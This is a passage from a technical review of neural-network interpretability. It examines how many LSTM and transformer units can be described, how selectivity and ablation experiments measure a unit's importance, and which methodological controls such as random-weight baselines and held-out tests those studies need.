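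The two positions are closer than they sound. Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to use intuition as a starting point, and they allow that an existence result means more when there was strong evidence against it. The 2015 cells partly meet that condition because the pieces of training text were so short. The cells were a good first result, but citing them later as evidence about networks in general was a mistake. A first result needs a follow-up, such as a count of errors on the test text.

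### Better ways to report units

The simplest remedy is to draw units at random and report how many were drawn. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, compared random samples of 50 neurons and 50 sparse-autoencoder features by hand. It also had a language model predict activations from written descriptions, using text that had not been used to write them. A paper can still include striking examples if it also reports how many units the researchers inspected, what criterion they used and how many units met it.

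Testing a unit's description on held-out text protects against chance patterns, but the experiment on BERT shows that the text should also come from more than one source. Researchers have to finalize the description before the test, or they can adjust it to fit the new passages too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points to pre-registration, in which researchers record a hypothesis and its test in advance, as one of the reforms psychology adopted after many of its published results failed to replicate.

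Some of the sets of examples shown to human raters should be decoys, and the raters should not know which sets come from real units. The BERT study showed that linear combinations of units can also appear to have a simple meaning, so a test without decoys could make single units seem special.

Raters also need to see more than the top examples, and labelling the extra examples can be expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that having three people label every image in a dataset for one description costs about $600. They cut the cost of a whole study of vision networks from $108,000 to $720 by choosing the most informative images, correcting for that choice and combining the ratings statistically. For quotations, brackets and line length, a script can label every character for free.

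The most demanding control is to repeat the whole analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a study in which a brain scan of a dead salmon seemed to show responses to human emotions, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for making many comparisons. The paper reproduced the effect by running 300 film-review sentences through a BERT with random weights and finding components that correlated "significantly" with sentiment. Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove these correlations, but other results are harder to interpret. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that features from random transformers often got interpretability scores similar to those from trained ones. Unlike the trained networks' features, however,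 those from random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens and did not become more abstract in later layers. *SAEBench* (2025) also reports only slightly higher automated scores for the trained network, but much better results on most tests that use labelled concepts.

For a character-level LSTM, this control would be more informative for some kinds of unit than for others. An untrained network could easily contain a unit that responds to a particular letter, since the letter is in the input. It could not contain a long-lived quotation cell, because small random weights keep the forget gate near 0.5. A cell then loses about half its stored value at every character, leaving only 0.1 percent after ten characters.

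## How many units are interpretable?

The best-known estimate of the share of cells that are interpretable comes from Karpathy's blog post. He wrote that many cells do nothing interpretable, but about 5 percent had learned "quite interesting and interpretible algorithms". The post doesn't explain how he made this estimate, including how many cells he looked at, which network they came from, or how he decided whether a cell was interpretable. Judging by the layer sizes and weights he mentions, his networks had between about 1,000 and 2,100 cells, so 5 percent could mean anywhere from about 50 to 100 cells.

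If he looked at only a sample of the cells, chance adds more uncertainty. Finding 5 interpretable cells among 100 random ones would be compatible with a true share of about 2 to 11 percent. The figure is best taken as the rough impression of someone who had looked at many cells that a small minority are interpretable and a patient search will find some.

### Gate statistics for every cell

Karpathy and colleagues (2015) report one measurement that covers all the cells. They recorded how often each gate was below 0.1 (left-saturated) and how often above 0.9 (right-saturated) while the networks processed the test text. They published the results as scatter plots with one dot per gate and described the pattern without giving counts.

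Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so their cells worked like running totals. None was below 0.1 almost all the time, so no cell started afresh at every character. No output gate was permanently open or shut. Surprisingly, gates in the first layer were mostly in between, whereas those in higher layers were often close to fully open or fully shut. This was true of all the models, and the researchers struggled to explain it.

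These statistics help narrow the search, because a quotation cell needs a forget gate that stays near 1. But 0.9 is a lenient cut-off, since a cell whose gate stays at that level loses almost all of its stored value within 50 characters. Even a cell that retains information for much longer may be storing something that nobody can describe.

The first-layer result suggests that the share of interpretable cells could differ between layers, because cells whose gates rarely saturate are poorly suited to holding a value for a long time or clearing it cleanly. If interpretable cells are rarer in the first layer, a single percentage for the whole network would understate how common they are in the upper layers. Neither the post nor the paper breaks the interpretable cells down by layer.

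### Studies of whole layers

Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a program called RNNVis that displays a whole layer at once. For every unit i and every word w, it calculates an expected response, which is the average change in the unit when the network reads that word:

s_i(w) = average of c_i(t) − c_i(t−1) over all positions t where the word is w

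The words that produce the unit's largest responses, positive or negative, then serve as its description. The researchers applied this method to two-layer word models trained on the Penn Treebank, including LSTMs with 200, 600 and 1,500 units per layer.

The relation between units and words was many-to-many. A typical word changed almost every unit, and a single unit could respond strongly to a whole set of words. In the smallest LSTM, for example, units 48 and 123 both responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs. Patterns were easier to see when the program sorted units and words into ten clusters each. The prepositions "with", "for", "by" and "as" fell into one word cluster, and modal verbs such as "would" and "could" fell into another. The prepositions were linked to two separate clusters of units.

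They also trained a 50-unit GRU, a gated network somewhat simpler than the LSTM, on restaurant reviews. The words "worst" and "excellent" produced nearly opposite responses across the layer, so sentiment in this network was spread over many units.

This doesn't contradict Karpathy's estimate, because the two methods detect different things. RNNVis averages a unit's response over all occurrences of a word, which removes the effect of context. For example, suppose a cell tracks quoted strings whose opening and closing marks are identical, rising by 1 at the opening mark and falling by 1 at the closing mark. Its expected response to the mark is zero, so RNNVis would miss it. The method also produces a list of top words for every unit, even when the list is unhelpful. Ming and colleagues set no criterion for counting a unit as interpretable, so they can't report what share of units are.

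Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence*, came closer to counting interpretable units. They trained LSTMs with 64 units on text in 16 languages, including English, Latin, Hindi and Chinese. For each unit, they correlated the cell state, the hidden state and the three gates with the length of the input. Some cell states tracked length, much like Karpathy's line-length cell, but no hidden state or gate was strongly correlated with it. However, they published only the best correlation for each component in each language, and not those for the other 63 units.

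Whether one examines cell states or hidden states matters for any count of interpretable units. A running total can keep growing in the cell state, but the hidden state is computed with tanh, which turns 2 into 0.96 and larger values into numbers even closer to 1. The same unit can therefore look like a counter in its cell state and a simple switch in its hidden state. Karpathy displayed both, and his 5 percent figure could depend on which he used.

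Qian and colleagues also described a few selective units. One responded to determiners such as "a", even after they had shuffled the sentence's words. Another was active for some prepositions, such as "in" in "worked in tandem", but not for those that form a unit of meaning with the verb, such as "over" in "spill over". They noted that not all units showed an interpretable pattern, but didn't report how many did. For their main measurements, they read grammatical properties from all 64 units together. The input and forget gates gave the best results and the cell states the worst, so a search confined to cell states could miss grammatical information that is easier to find in the gates.

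Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, trained character-level networks in several languages on text without word boundaries. The networks still learned "to some extent" to track where words begin and end. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez's word unit came from a network that could see spaces, so this result makes it more plausible that networks track words and not only spaces. But a network can track word boundaries with one unit or with hundreds, so the finding alone doesn't establish what fraction of units are interpretable.

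### Clean counters on artificial tasks

Interpretable units are much easier to find in networks trained on artificial languages. In the bracket network that Suzgun and colleagues plotted, six of the eight units (75 percent) were counters. The researchers chose this one network from those with perfect test scores.

Another pair of their experiments shows how much the task matters. Both used LSTMs with four units and strings from the same grammar, which had two kinds of bracket, and only the correct answers differed. After "([", the interleaved task allows either closing bracket, so two independent counts are enough. The nested task allows only "]", so the network has to store the order in which the brackets opened.

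On the interleaved task the LSTMs were almost always right, and their cells looked like separate counters, as in the larger network. On the nested task the best LSTM got only 48 percent of short strings and 1.5 percent of long ones completely right, and its cells followed no simple pattern, which might just reflect its failure to learn the task. But another four-unit LSTM, which had to predict only the last closing bracket of a nested string, reached perfect accuracy, though its cells seemed to count in some complicated way. So even a very small network that processes only brackets can succeed without easily interpretable units.

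Network size is another possible explanation. Suzgun and colleagues deliberately used fewer than ten units, partly to make the networks easier to interpret. A network with eight units and six counts to keep has little room to spread each count over several cells, whereas a network with 700 cells could record that a quotation is open in one cell or in twenty. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem supports this explanation only indirectly, because it concerns matches between networks rather than interpretability.

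The existing studies can't separate the effect of network size from the effect of the task. Separating them would require networks of several sizes, trained on the same text and judged by the same criterion. Ming and colleagues had suitable LSTMs, with 200, 600 and 1,500 units per layer, but they didn't count the interpretable units in each.

Another advantage of artificial tasks is that the researcher knows in advance every property the network needs. With six kinds of bracket, there are six depths to look for. Nobody has such a list for *War and Peace*, which may explain some of the difference in base rates.

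The available counts for recurrent units are therefore hard to compare.

| Source | Units counted | Criterion | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | Not stated | His own judgement | About 5% |
| Kementchedjhieva and Lopez | 256 | The five strongest contexts look meaningful | About 40 (16%) |
| Qian and colleagues | 64 per model | A visible preference for certain words | "Not all" |
| Suzgun and colleagues | 8 in one network | The cell state follows the depth of one kind of bracket | 6 (75%) |

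### An automatic search for descriptions

A program can apply the same criterion to every unit, which removes one source of disagreement. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for logical formulas that describe when a unit is active. One of their networks read two sentences with a recurrent encoder and judged whether the second followed from the first. They analysed units in a non-recurrent layer of 1,024 units just before the output. They left out the recurrent units, which they considered too far from the final decision, so their results are only indirect evidence about recurrent cells.

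The program built formulas from more than 4,000 simple statements, such as "the second sentence contains *sleeping*", "the first sentence contains a noun" or "the sentences share more than half their words". It scored each statement with the ratio from the earlier "pet" and "animal" example, dividing the number of inputs where the unit was active and the statement was true by the number where at least one of these held. It kept the ten best statements, combined each with another statement using AND, OR or NOT, kept the ten best results, and repeated this up to a fixed length. The inputs were 10,000 pairs of sentences, and Mu and Andreas considered only units active on at least 500 of them.

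Many units followed crude rules. One was active when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second, and others responded to "nobody" or to a large overlap in wording. Mu and Andreas used the "nobody" unit to construct an example that the network misclassified. Given "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", the network correctly predicted that "The ladies are cooking" follows. When they changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network classified it as a contradiction, though the first sentence neither implies it nor rules it out. This shows that the unit's description helps to predict the network's errors, but it doesn't isolate the unit's own effect, because changing the sentence alters many other units too.

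The higher a unit's description scored, the less accurate the network tended to be on inputs that activated the unit (correlation −0.60). In an image network, the correlation was +0.31. Mu and Andreas attribute the difference to the statements available for describing units. Those for images named objects and scenes relevant to the task, whereas those for sentences could capture only shortcuts. A high proportion of interpretable units can thus mean that a network relies on simple rules that often fail.

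### How the threshold sets the base rate

The paper's appendix lists sentence units in order, without selecting the interesting ones, but omits those shown in the main text. Scored with formulas of up to five statements, 21 of these units range from 0.127 to 0.422. The share of units that count as interpretable depends almost entirely on the score threshold.

| Minimum score | Units that pass (of 21) | Base rate |
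|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 15 | 71% |
| 0.3 | 8 | 38% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% |

There is no natural gap in the scores that would justify one threshold over another. The same score can also mean different things for different units. Suppose a unit is active on a share p of the inputs, and an unrelated description is true of a share q. The expected score is then

pq / (p + q − pq)

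If the unit is active on 5 percent of inputs and the description is true of 5 percent, an unrelated description scores about 0.03, so a score of 0.3 is strong evidence of a match. If both shares are 50 percent, an unrelated description scores 0.33. A description that is true of every input is uninformative, but its score equals the share of inputs on which the unit is active, so it gets 0.6 for a unit that is active 60 percent of the time.

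Unit 473 in the paper is an example of this problem. It has the highest score of all the sentence units shown, 0.586. Its formula requires the first sentence to contain a noun and the second not to contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody", which must be true of most pairs of sentences. Mu and Andreas labelled this unit "unclear". The unit that responds to "man" in only the first sentence scores just 0.123, though they could easily say what it does. A threshold of 0.2 would include unit 473 but exclude the "man" unit.

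In the image network, they also judged a random sample of 128 units by eye, using formulas of up to ten statements. They found that 88 (69 percent) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while the others were polysemantic. The average score in that network was 0.099. A threshold of 0.2 would have rejected most of the units they judged meaningful.

The permitted length of a formula has a similar effect. In the image network, allowing ten statements instead of one raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099. In the sentence network, scores were still rising after 30 statements, but few people would call a formula that long a simple property. Very short formulas, however, reveal little about individual units. When only one statement was allowed, 17 sentence units had the same best description, which was that the first sentence contains a singular noun.

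### Units that nobody has explained

A unit that fails such a test may still represent a concept that nobody tested. Mu and Andreas found a unit in an image network whose best formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The pictures had vertical rails in common, but the list of concepts had no entry for them, so the formula looked like a random mixture. Mu and Andreas caution that the lack of an explanation doesn't prove that a network lacks the concept.

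*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, points out that searching a corpus can also fail to reveal what a unit responds to, because it may never occur in that corpus. One remedy is to generate new sentences that activate the unit as strongly as possible, but these are often nonsensical. The survey also raises the possibility that networks learn new concepts that don't correspond to the categories linguists use.

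A search can miss a unit even when every relevant concept is on its list. For example, a unit might be active when the text is inside a quotation or a bracket, but not both. If each occurs half the time, independently of the other, the unit is also active half the time and has zero correlation with either concept. Each concept scores 0.33, the same as an unrelated concept of equal frequency. The formula "quotation OR bracket" would score 0.67, and excluding the cases where both hold would raise this to 1. But a search that keeps only the ten best single concepts may discard quotations and brackets before combining them.

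The true share of interpretable units may be higher or lower than a published base rate such as Karpathy's 5 percent. A base rate counts only the units that somebody managed to describe, so it may miss others that could be described. Loose criteria inflate such rates by including units whose descriptions are accidental or empty.

### Counts in transformers

Later counts in transformers covered many more neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe each of the 307,200 neurons in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL, and then to predict each neuron's activity from the description alone. The predictions scored at least 0.8 for slightly more than 1,000 neurons, about a third of a percent. This is far below Karpathy's figure, but a score of 0.8 is a far stricter standard than an interesting pattern of colours, and GPT-4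 may have missed descriptions that a person would have found.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) counted neurons without relying on descriptions of them. They compared models trained from five different random starting points and looked for neurons that were consistently active on the same text. Depending on the model, between 1 and 5 percent of neurons had such counterparts in the other models. A neuron that recurs across models is not necessarily interpretable, though many of these neurons did have clear descriptions.

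Much of the newer work scores features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, and it often reports averages. An average alone doesn't show how many features are interpretable. For instance, the average correlation of 0.33 in Chen's test of feature descriptions could mean that a third of the features had perfect descriptions and the rest had useless ones, or that nearly all of them had mediocre ones.

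## Do interpretable units matter more than others?

If about 5 percent of cells are interpretable, as Karpathy estimated, a network might depend on those cells more than on all the others, or it might perform just as well without them. To find out, a researcher has to measure how easily a person can describe each unit and how much the network's performance drops without it, and then compare the two. The best-known comparisons come from image classifiers and use selectivity for one class of image as a stand-in for interpretability.

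### Selectivity and damage in image networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, borrowed their measure of selectivity from neuroscience. They averaged each unit's activity over the test images of each class and calculated

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the highest class average and μ_rest is the mean over all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1, and a unit that is equally active for all of them scores 0. The index doesn't capture some kinds of information. For example, a unit whose averages for ten classes are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 helps to tell all ten apart but scores only 0.33. The researchers therefore repeated their experiments with mutual information, which also reflects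 information about several classes, and got similar results.

They tested a fully connected network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and convolutional networks on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, they counted each feature map (the output of one filter across the image) as a unit. They fixed each unit at zero, recorded how much the test loss rose, and calculated the rank correlation between the units' selectivity and the rise in loss. The correlation is 1 if ranking the units by selectivity gives the same order as ranking them by the rise in loss, and −1 if it gives the reverse order.

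The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet too, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. On CIFAR-10, selectivity rose with depth while ablation did more damage in the early layers, and these two trends alone would produce a negative correlation across the whole network. When Morcos and colleagues examined each layer separately, they found that early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship and that later layers showed none.

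They also found that networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, were more sensitive to ablation than networks trained on real labels. Among 200 networks trained on the unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. They suggested, based on all these results, that highly selective units may harm performance and that studying them may give a misleading picture of the network.

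The paper cites the sentiment neuron as one of the selective units that had attracted attention, but its experiments included no recurrent networks. They also measured selectivity only for the classes the networks had to predict, and selectivity for other features might behave differently, according to the paper. The selectivity index can't be applied directly to an LSTM, because an LSTM's hidden values can be negative. For example, a cell that averages 0.76 inside quotations and −0.70 outside would score about 24, although the index is meant to have a maximum of 1.

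### One class out of 365

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that most of the damage doesn't show up in overall accuracy. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place and had a unit that responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points on at least one class.

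Looking for the worst-hit class is another way of choosing striking examples. The researchers had 200 test images per class. Suppose an ablation changed a tenth of the answers in every class, and each change was equally likely to make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. The change in a class's accuracy would then have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and the largest drop among 365 classes would be 6 or 7 points by chance. This can't explain the largest drops, and chance also seems unlikely to explain why youth hostels and bedrooms were the classes affected for a unit that responds to beds.

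A control experiment by Zhou and colleagues supports this. They applied a random rotation to the layer's activity, set one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotated back, which removes a random direction instead of a unit. Removing a unit reduced accuracy on the worst-hit classes more than removing a random direction did, so single units were special to some extent in these networks. The difference in overall accuracy was tiny.

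They confirmed that selectivity is a poor predictor of the loss in overall accuracy, but found it a good predictor of the loss on the worst-hit class. It was less good at predicting which class that would be. A simple classifier trained on units from three networks, using their selectivity for each class, identified the worst-hit class for 38 percent of the units in two other networks. Random guessing among the 365 classes would be right about 0.3 percent of the time.

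Recognising a class usually did not depend on a single unit either. The researchers removed units one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing the first five lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

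The two papers agree about overall accuracy but differ on whether it is the right measure. It is clearly the wrong measure for a unit with a narrow function. Suppose ablating a quotation cell makes every closing quotation mark 40 times less probable and leaves the other predictions unchanged. If one character in 200 is a closing mark, the loss on closing marks rises by 3.7, but the average loss per character rises by only 0.018, which would be easy to overlook.

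### Two units that back each other up

A targeted test can still miss a unit's function if another unit can take over. Let A and B be two quotation cells, each with a hidden value of 0.76 inside quotations and 0 outside. A unit in the next layer combines them as

v = tanh(5·h_A + 5·h_B)

After a full stop, the network gives the closing quotation mark a score of −5 + 6v and all other characters a combined score of 0. The table below shows the result inside a quotation.

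| Cells removed | h_A | h_B | v | Probability of a closing mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 73% |
| A | 0 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 73% |
| B | 0.76 | 0 | 1.00 | 73% |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |

Either cell, A or B, is enough on its own to drive v almost to its maximum, so removing one changes nothing. Removing both leaves the network almost unable to close a quotation. An experimenter who removed cells only one at a time would conclude that neither matters, and perhaps that the network doesn't track quotations at all. The importance of A therefore depends on whether B is intact.

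Unlike the idle copy in the earlier example, both of these cells influence the output, but single ablations can't distinguish the two cases.

The obvious remedy is to test units in groups, but the number of groups grows quickly with group size. A layer of 650 units has 210,925 pairs and about 46 million groups of three. Testing every pair in a layer is feasible in a small network. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) did this in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, using a digit classifier whose first hidden layer had 20 units. They found that removing some pairs together did more harm than the sum of the harm from removing each unit alone. For one pair, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes when both units were removed, but not when only one was.

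Meyes and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, but the extra loss from removing units together doesn't prove that they carry the same information. Suppose the correct digit leads the runner-up by 3 points, and two units each contribute 2 points to that lead from different parts of the image. The network still answers correctly if either unit is removed, because a lead of 1 point remains, but removing both puts the correct digit 1 point behind.

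Redundancy may also explain why deleting some well-known units has had little effect. For example, in *Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) found that deleting the sentiment neuron only marginally affected a classifier's ability to detect sentiment.

### What to put in a unit's place

An experimenter removes a unit by replacing its value, usually with zero or the unit's average, and the choice can change the result.

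Many units in image networks often output zero, so zero is a natural value to fix them at. Morcos and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that fixing units at their averages did more damage than fixing them at zero, so they used zero throughout. In an LSTM, zero can mean different things for different cells. For the two cells in the table, zero signals "no quotation", so setting them to zero gives the rest of the network false information inside quotations and correct information everywhere else. For a cell that is at 0.76 inside quotations and −0.76 outside, zero is a value it may never have taken in training.

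The average can also be a value that a cell never takes. This last cell, for example, averages −0.46 if a fifth of the text is inside quotations. But the average works better than zero for a unit that hardly varies. If a cell stays at 0.9 whatever the text, it carries no information, but the network may rely on it as a constant. Setting it to zero shifts every score that depends on it, while fixing it at its average does no harm.

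Damage after an ablation can therefore come from the loss of information or from activity that the rest of the network can't process correctly. Copying the unit's value from another passage can reduce the second problem, because the unit really takes that value. The copied value may still conflict with the values of other units, for example if one quotation cell is on and another that normally switches on with it is off. The result is more convincing if replacing the unit's value with zero, its average or a copied value causes similar damage on the same characters than if only one replacement is tested.

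### Retraining after the removal

Some researchers remove units and then retrain the network. This tests whether a network could perform well without those units, not whether the original network used them.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, provide a clear example. They fixed one coordinate d at zero and measured the relative increase in the loss S, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label:

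I(d) = average of (S without d − S) / S

The paper's formula has the opposite sign, but its results use the sign given here. Because the increase is relative, examples on which the network was already confident count for more. A fall in probability from 99 to 90 percent gives an importance of 9.5, while a fall from 50 to 10 percent gives 2.3.

Li and colleagues erased coordinates in networks that assign words labels such as parts of speech. These networks were not recurrent, and the coordinates belonged to the 50-number GloVe vectors that represented the input words. The study also included recurrent networks, but there the researchers erased words instead of coordinates. Coordinate 31 was by far the most important for almost every task. Its size was related to how common a word is, so it was also fairly interpretable.

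When they removed coordinate 31 and retrained the networks, coordinate 26, which was also related to word frequency, became dominant. When they removed both and retrained, importance spread over many of the other coordinates. Accuracy at labelling parts of speech was 91.2 percent with all the coordinates, 91.5 percent without coordinate 31 and 91.4 percent without either. Only the prediction of word frequency got noticeably worse. So although the original networks depended heavily on one describable coordinate, the retrained networks labelled parts of speech equally well without it.

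Large networks can also recover from much heavier damage. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from one of the two most important layers of VGG-19, an image network. After one pass through the training data, its top-five accuracy (how often the correct class was among its five highest-ranked answers) was within a percentage point of the original. They repeated this until about 80 percent of the layer's filters were gone, and the network still recovered to within 4 points of its original accuracy. Retraining therefore tends to make every unit look dispensable, even those whose removal was very harmful at first.

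### Changing selectivity during training

The earlier experiments by Morcos and colleagues started with finished networks, so they couldn't show whether a network has to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by adding selectivity to the training objective:

loss = classification loss − α · (mean selectivity of the units)

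A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. They trained 20 image networks for each setting.

On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, ordinary training produced a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6 percent. A moderate penalty on selectivity lowered it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6 percent. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as after ordinary training, and below 0.10 it got steadily worse. On CIFAR-10, the penalty could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by around 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength tested, and the strongest reward cut accuracy on Tiny ImageNet to about 25 percent.

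A network could avoid the penalty by rotating its code, so that each class is still easy to read from a weighted sum of units but not from any single unit. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective weighted sum in each layer. In all but the last two convolutional layers, the selectivity of this sum also fell as the penalty increased, so selectivity had not simply moved from single units to weighted sums. In those last two layers, it stayed about the same whatever the penalty.

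These experiments show convincingly that image networks can do without much of the class selectivity they normally develop, but an ordinary network may still use its selective units. A network trained with the penalty may solve the task differently, much as the retrained networks of Li and colleagues switched to other coordinates. The bed unit, for example, mattered for recognising bedrooms in the network that had it, even if another network could recognise them without such a unit.

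Class selectivity is also only one kind of selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos mention a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units that were more selective for edge orientation did more harm than removing less selective units. Edges are input features that help with many classes, and in this respect a quotation cell is more like an edge detector than a bedroom detector. Researchers could use the same training method on a character-level LSTM, penalizing any cell that tracks whether a quotation is open.

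### Ranking neurons in LSTMs

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) ran ablation experiments on LSTMs trained for translation and language modelling. The part of the translation network that reads the source sentence had two bidirectional layers, with 2,000 neurons in total. The researchers ranked these neurons in two ways.

One study ranked neurons without relying on human descriptions. It trained three networks for each pair of languages, each on a different third of the data, and scored every neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in the other two networks. Removing the 50 highest-scoring neurons lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations. Removing the 50 lowest-scoring neurons lowered it by only 0.5 points. The pattern was the same in the study's language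 models.

The other ranking measures something closer to interpretability. The researchers trained a linear classifier to predict grammatical or semantic labels from the neurons, and ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the classifier. Removing the top neurons on this list hurt translation less than removing the first list's top neurons, but more than removing its bottom ones. The neurons most useful for predicting these labels therefore weren't the ones that mattered most for translation.

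Leavitt and Morcos cite this work as evidence that removing linguistically selective units does more damage than removing less selective ones. This is a generous reading, because the comparison was with the neurons that had the weakest counterparts in other networks, and a typical neuron could matter much more than those. Comparing the interpretable neurons with random ones would have been more informative.

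The two lists overlapped. Both included neurons that tracked a word's position in the sentence, and the first also included neurons for punctuation, conjunctions and determiners such as "the". *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), a companion paper, reports that neurons detecting parentheses ranked highly in most of the models by the same kind of correlation, and compares them to Karpathy's cells. This is some of the best evidence that units like the famous ones are among the important units in a recurrent network. But the evidence is about a group of neurons, and the parenthesis neurons may have contributed little to the loss of 15 to 20 points.

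Dalvi and colleagues also measured how widely grammatical information is spread across neurons. They kept only the top or bottom 10 percent of neurons in the second ranking, set the rest to zero and tested the classifier. Then they trained a new classifier on the remaining neurons. These are the results for English parts of speech.

| Network | All neurons | Top 10%, old classifier | Bottom 10%, old classifier | Top 10%, new classifier | Bottom 10%, new classifier |
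|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 93.5% | 69.8% | 15.8% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| Language model | 92.9% | 54.2% | 18.4% | 85.8% | 62.4% |

The bottom neurons seemed almost useless when judged by the old classifier, but a new classifier could extract a lot of information from them. Much of this information may have been the identity of the word, since giving each word its most common label is 91.6 percent accurate. Even so, the old classifier's weights greatly understated how informative these neurons were. A neuron may rank low in such a list only because the classifier relied on other neurons carrying the same information.

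### Neurons specialised for one label

Xin, Lin and Yu (2019), in *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, found much the same pattern in LSTMs as Zhou and colleagues had found in image networks. They devised a measure of how sensitive each memory neuron was to each label the networks predicted. Some neurons specialised in a subset of the labels. Removing an arbitrary neuron had little effect on overall accuracy, but removing neurons specialised for a label significantly lowered accuracy on that label.

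The sensitivity measure predicted the damage, which makes this a stronger test than searching for the worst-hit label after the ablation. It also shows that specialised units can matter in an LSTM, not only in a convolutional network. However, Xin and colleagues measured sensitivity to the labels the networks were trained to predict. A character-level language model is not trained on labels for quotations or line length, so a cell that tracks one of these affects the output less directly. A neuron sensitive to a label may also respond to a mixture of words with no simple description.

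### Controllers and integrators

*Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (Chien, Zhang and Honey, 2020) compared chosen units with random ones, as a fair test requires. The study used a word-level LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia, and focused on the second layer.

They first measured how long earlier text influences each unit. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* and gave the network the second part of each, after its real beginning and after each of 30 beginnings taken from elsewhere in the novel. Any difference in a unit's activity during the second part must come from the earlier text. The unit's timescale is the number of words this difference takes to halve. Of the 635 units they could measure, about 70 percent had a timescale under three words and about 13 percent had one over seven.

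Chien and colleagues then looked at the weights through which each unit influences the input and forget gates of the others. Nine units, many with medium or long timescales, formed a densely connected core, and they called these units controllers. They used the term integrators for another ten units, which had long timescales but a pattern of outgoing weights close to the layer's average.

They removed each group in turn, as well as random groups of the same size from the same layer, and measured the change in the probability of the correct next word. The test used 100 batches of 1,000 words from Wikipedia. The results below are in Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical variation among batches. Negative values mean that removing the chosen units lowered the probability more than removing random ones.

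| Units removed | All words | Last word of each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 controllers | −4.85 | 0.67 |
| 10 integrators | 2.50 | −0.34 |

Removing the controllers was more harmful than removing random units over the text as a whole, but less harmful at the ends of sentences. The integrators showed the opposite pattern. This fits the idea that the integrators carry information from earlier in the sentence, which should be most useful near its end, although their effect there was small (p = 0.017). The average over all words alone would have made the integrators seem less important than random units.

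The d of −4.85 is so large mainly because the controllers did more harm in nearly every batch, which could be true even if the probabilities changed very little. It also doesn't account for variation between random groups of nine units, and in a layer of 650 some groups will matter far more than others.

Chien and colleagues describe the ablations as preliminary, and parts of the underlying pattern didn't appear in other networks. A character-level LSTM had controllers but no integrators. In a smaller word-level LSTM and a GRU, units with longer timescales didn't have more strong connections.

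The researchers chose these units by their timescales and weights, not by whether anyone could describe what they did. The functions of almost all the long-timescale units are unknown. One exception is a unit that earlier researchers had linked to sentence structure. It had more strong connections to the gates than any other unit in the layer. Those earlier researchers also found two units whose removal affected grammatical number, so a few describable units in this network seem to be influential.

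None of these experiments ranked recurrent units by how easily a person can describe them and then compared the effects of removing them. This would be fairly simple with a character-level LSTM, because a script can score how well each cell tracks quotations, brackets and line position. The interpretable cells should be compared with random cells that have weights of similar size. Otherwise, interpretable cells might seem important only because they have large weights, since Zhou and colleagues found that the size of a unit's weights predicted damage to both overall accuracy and the worst-hit class.

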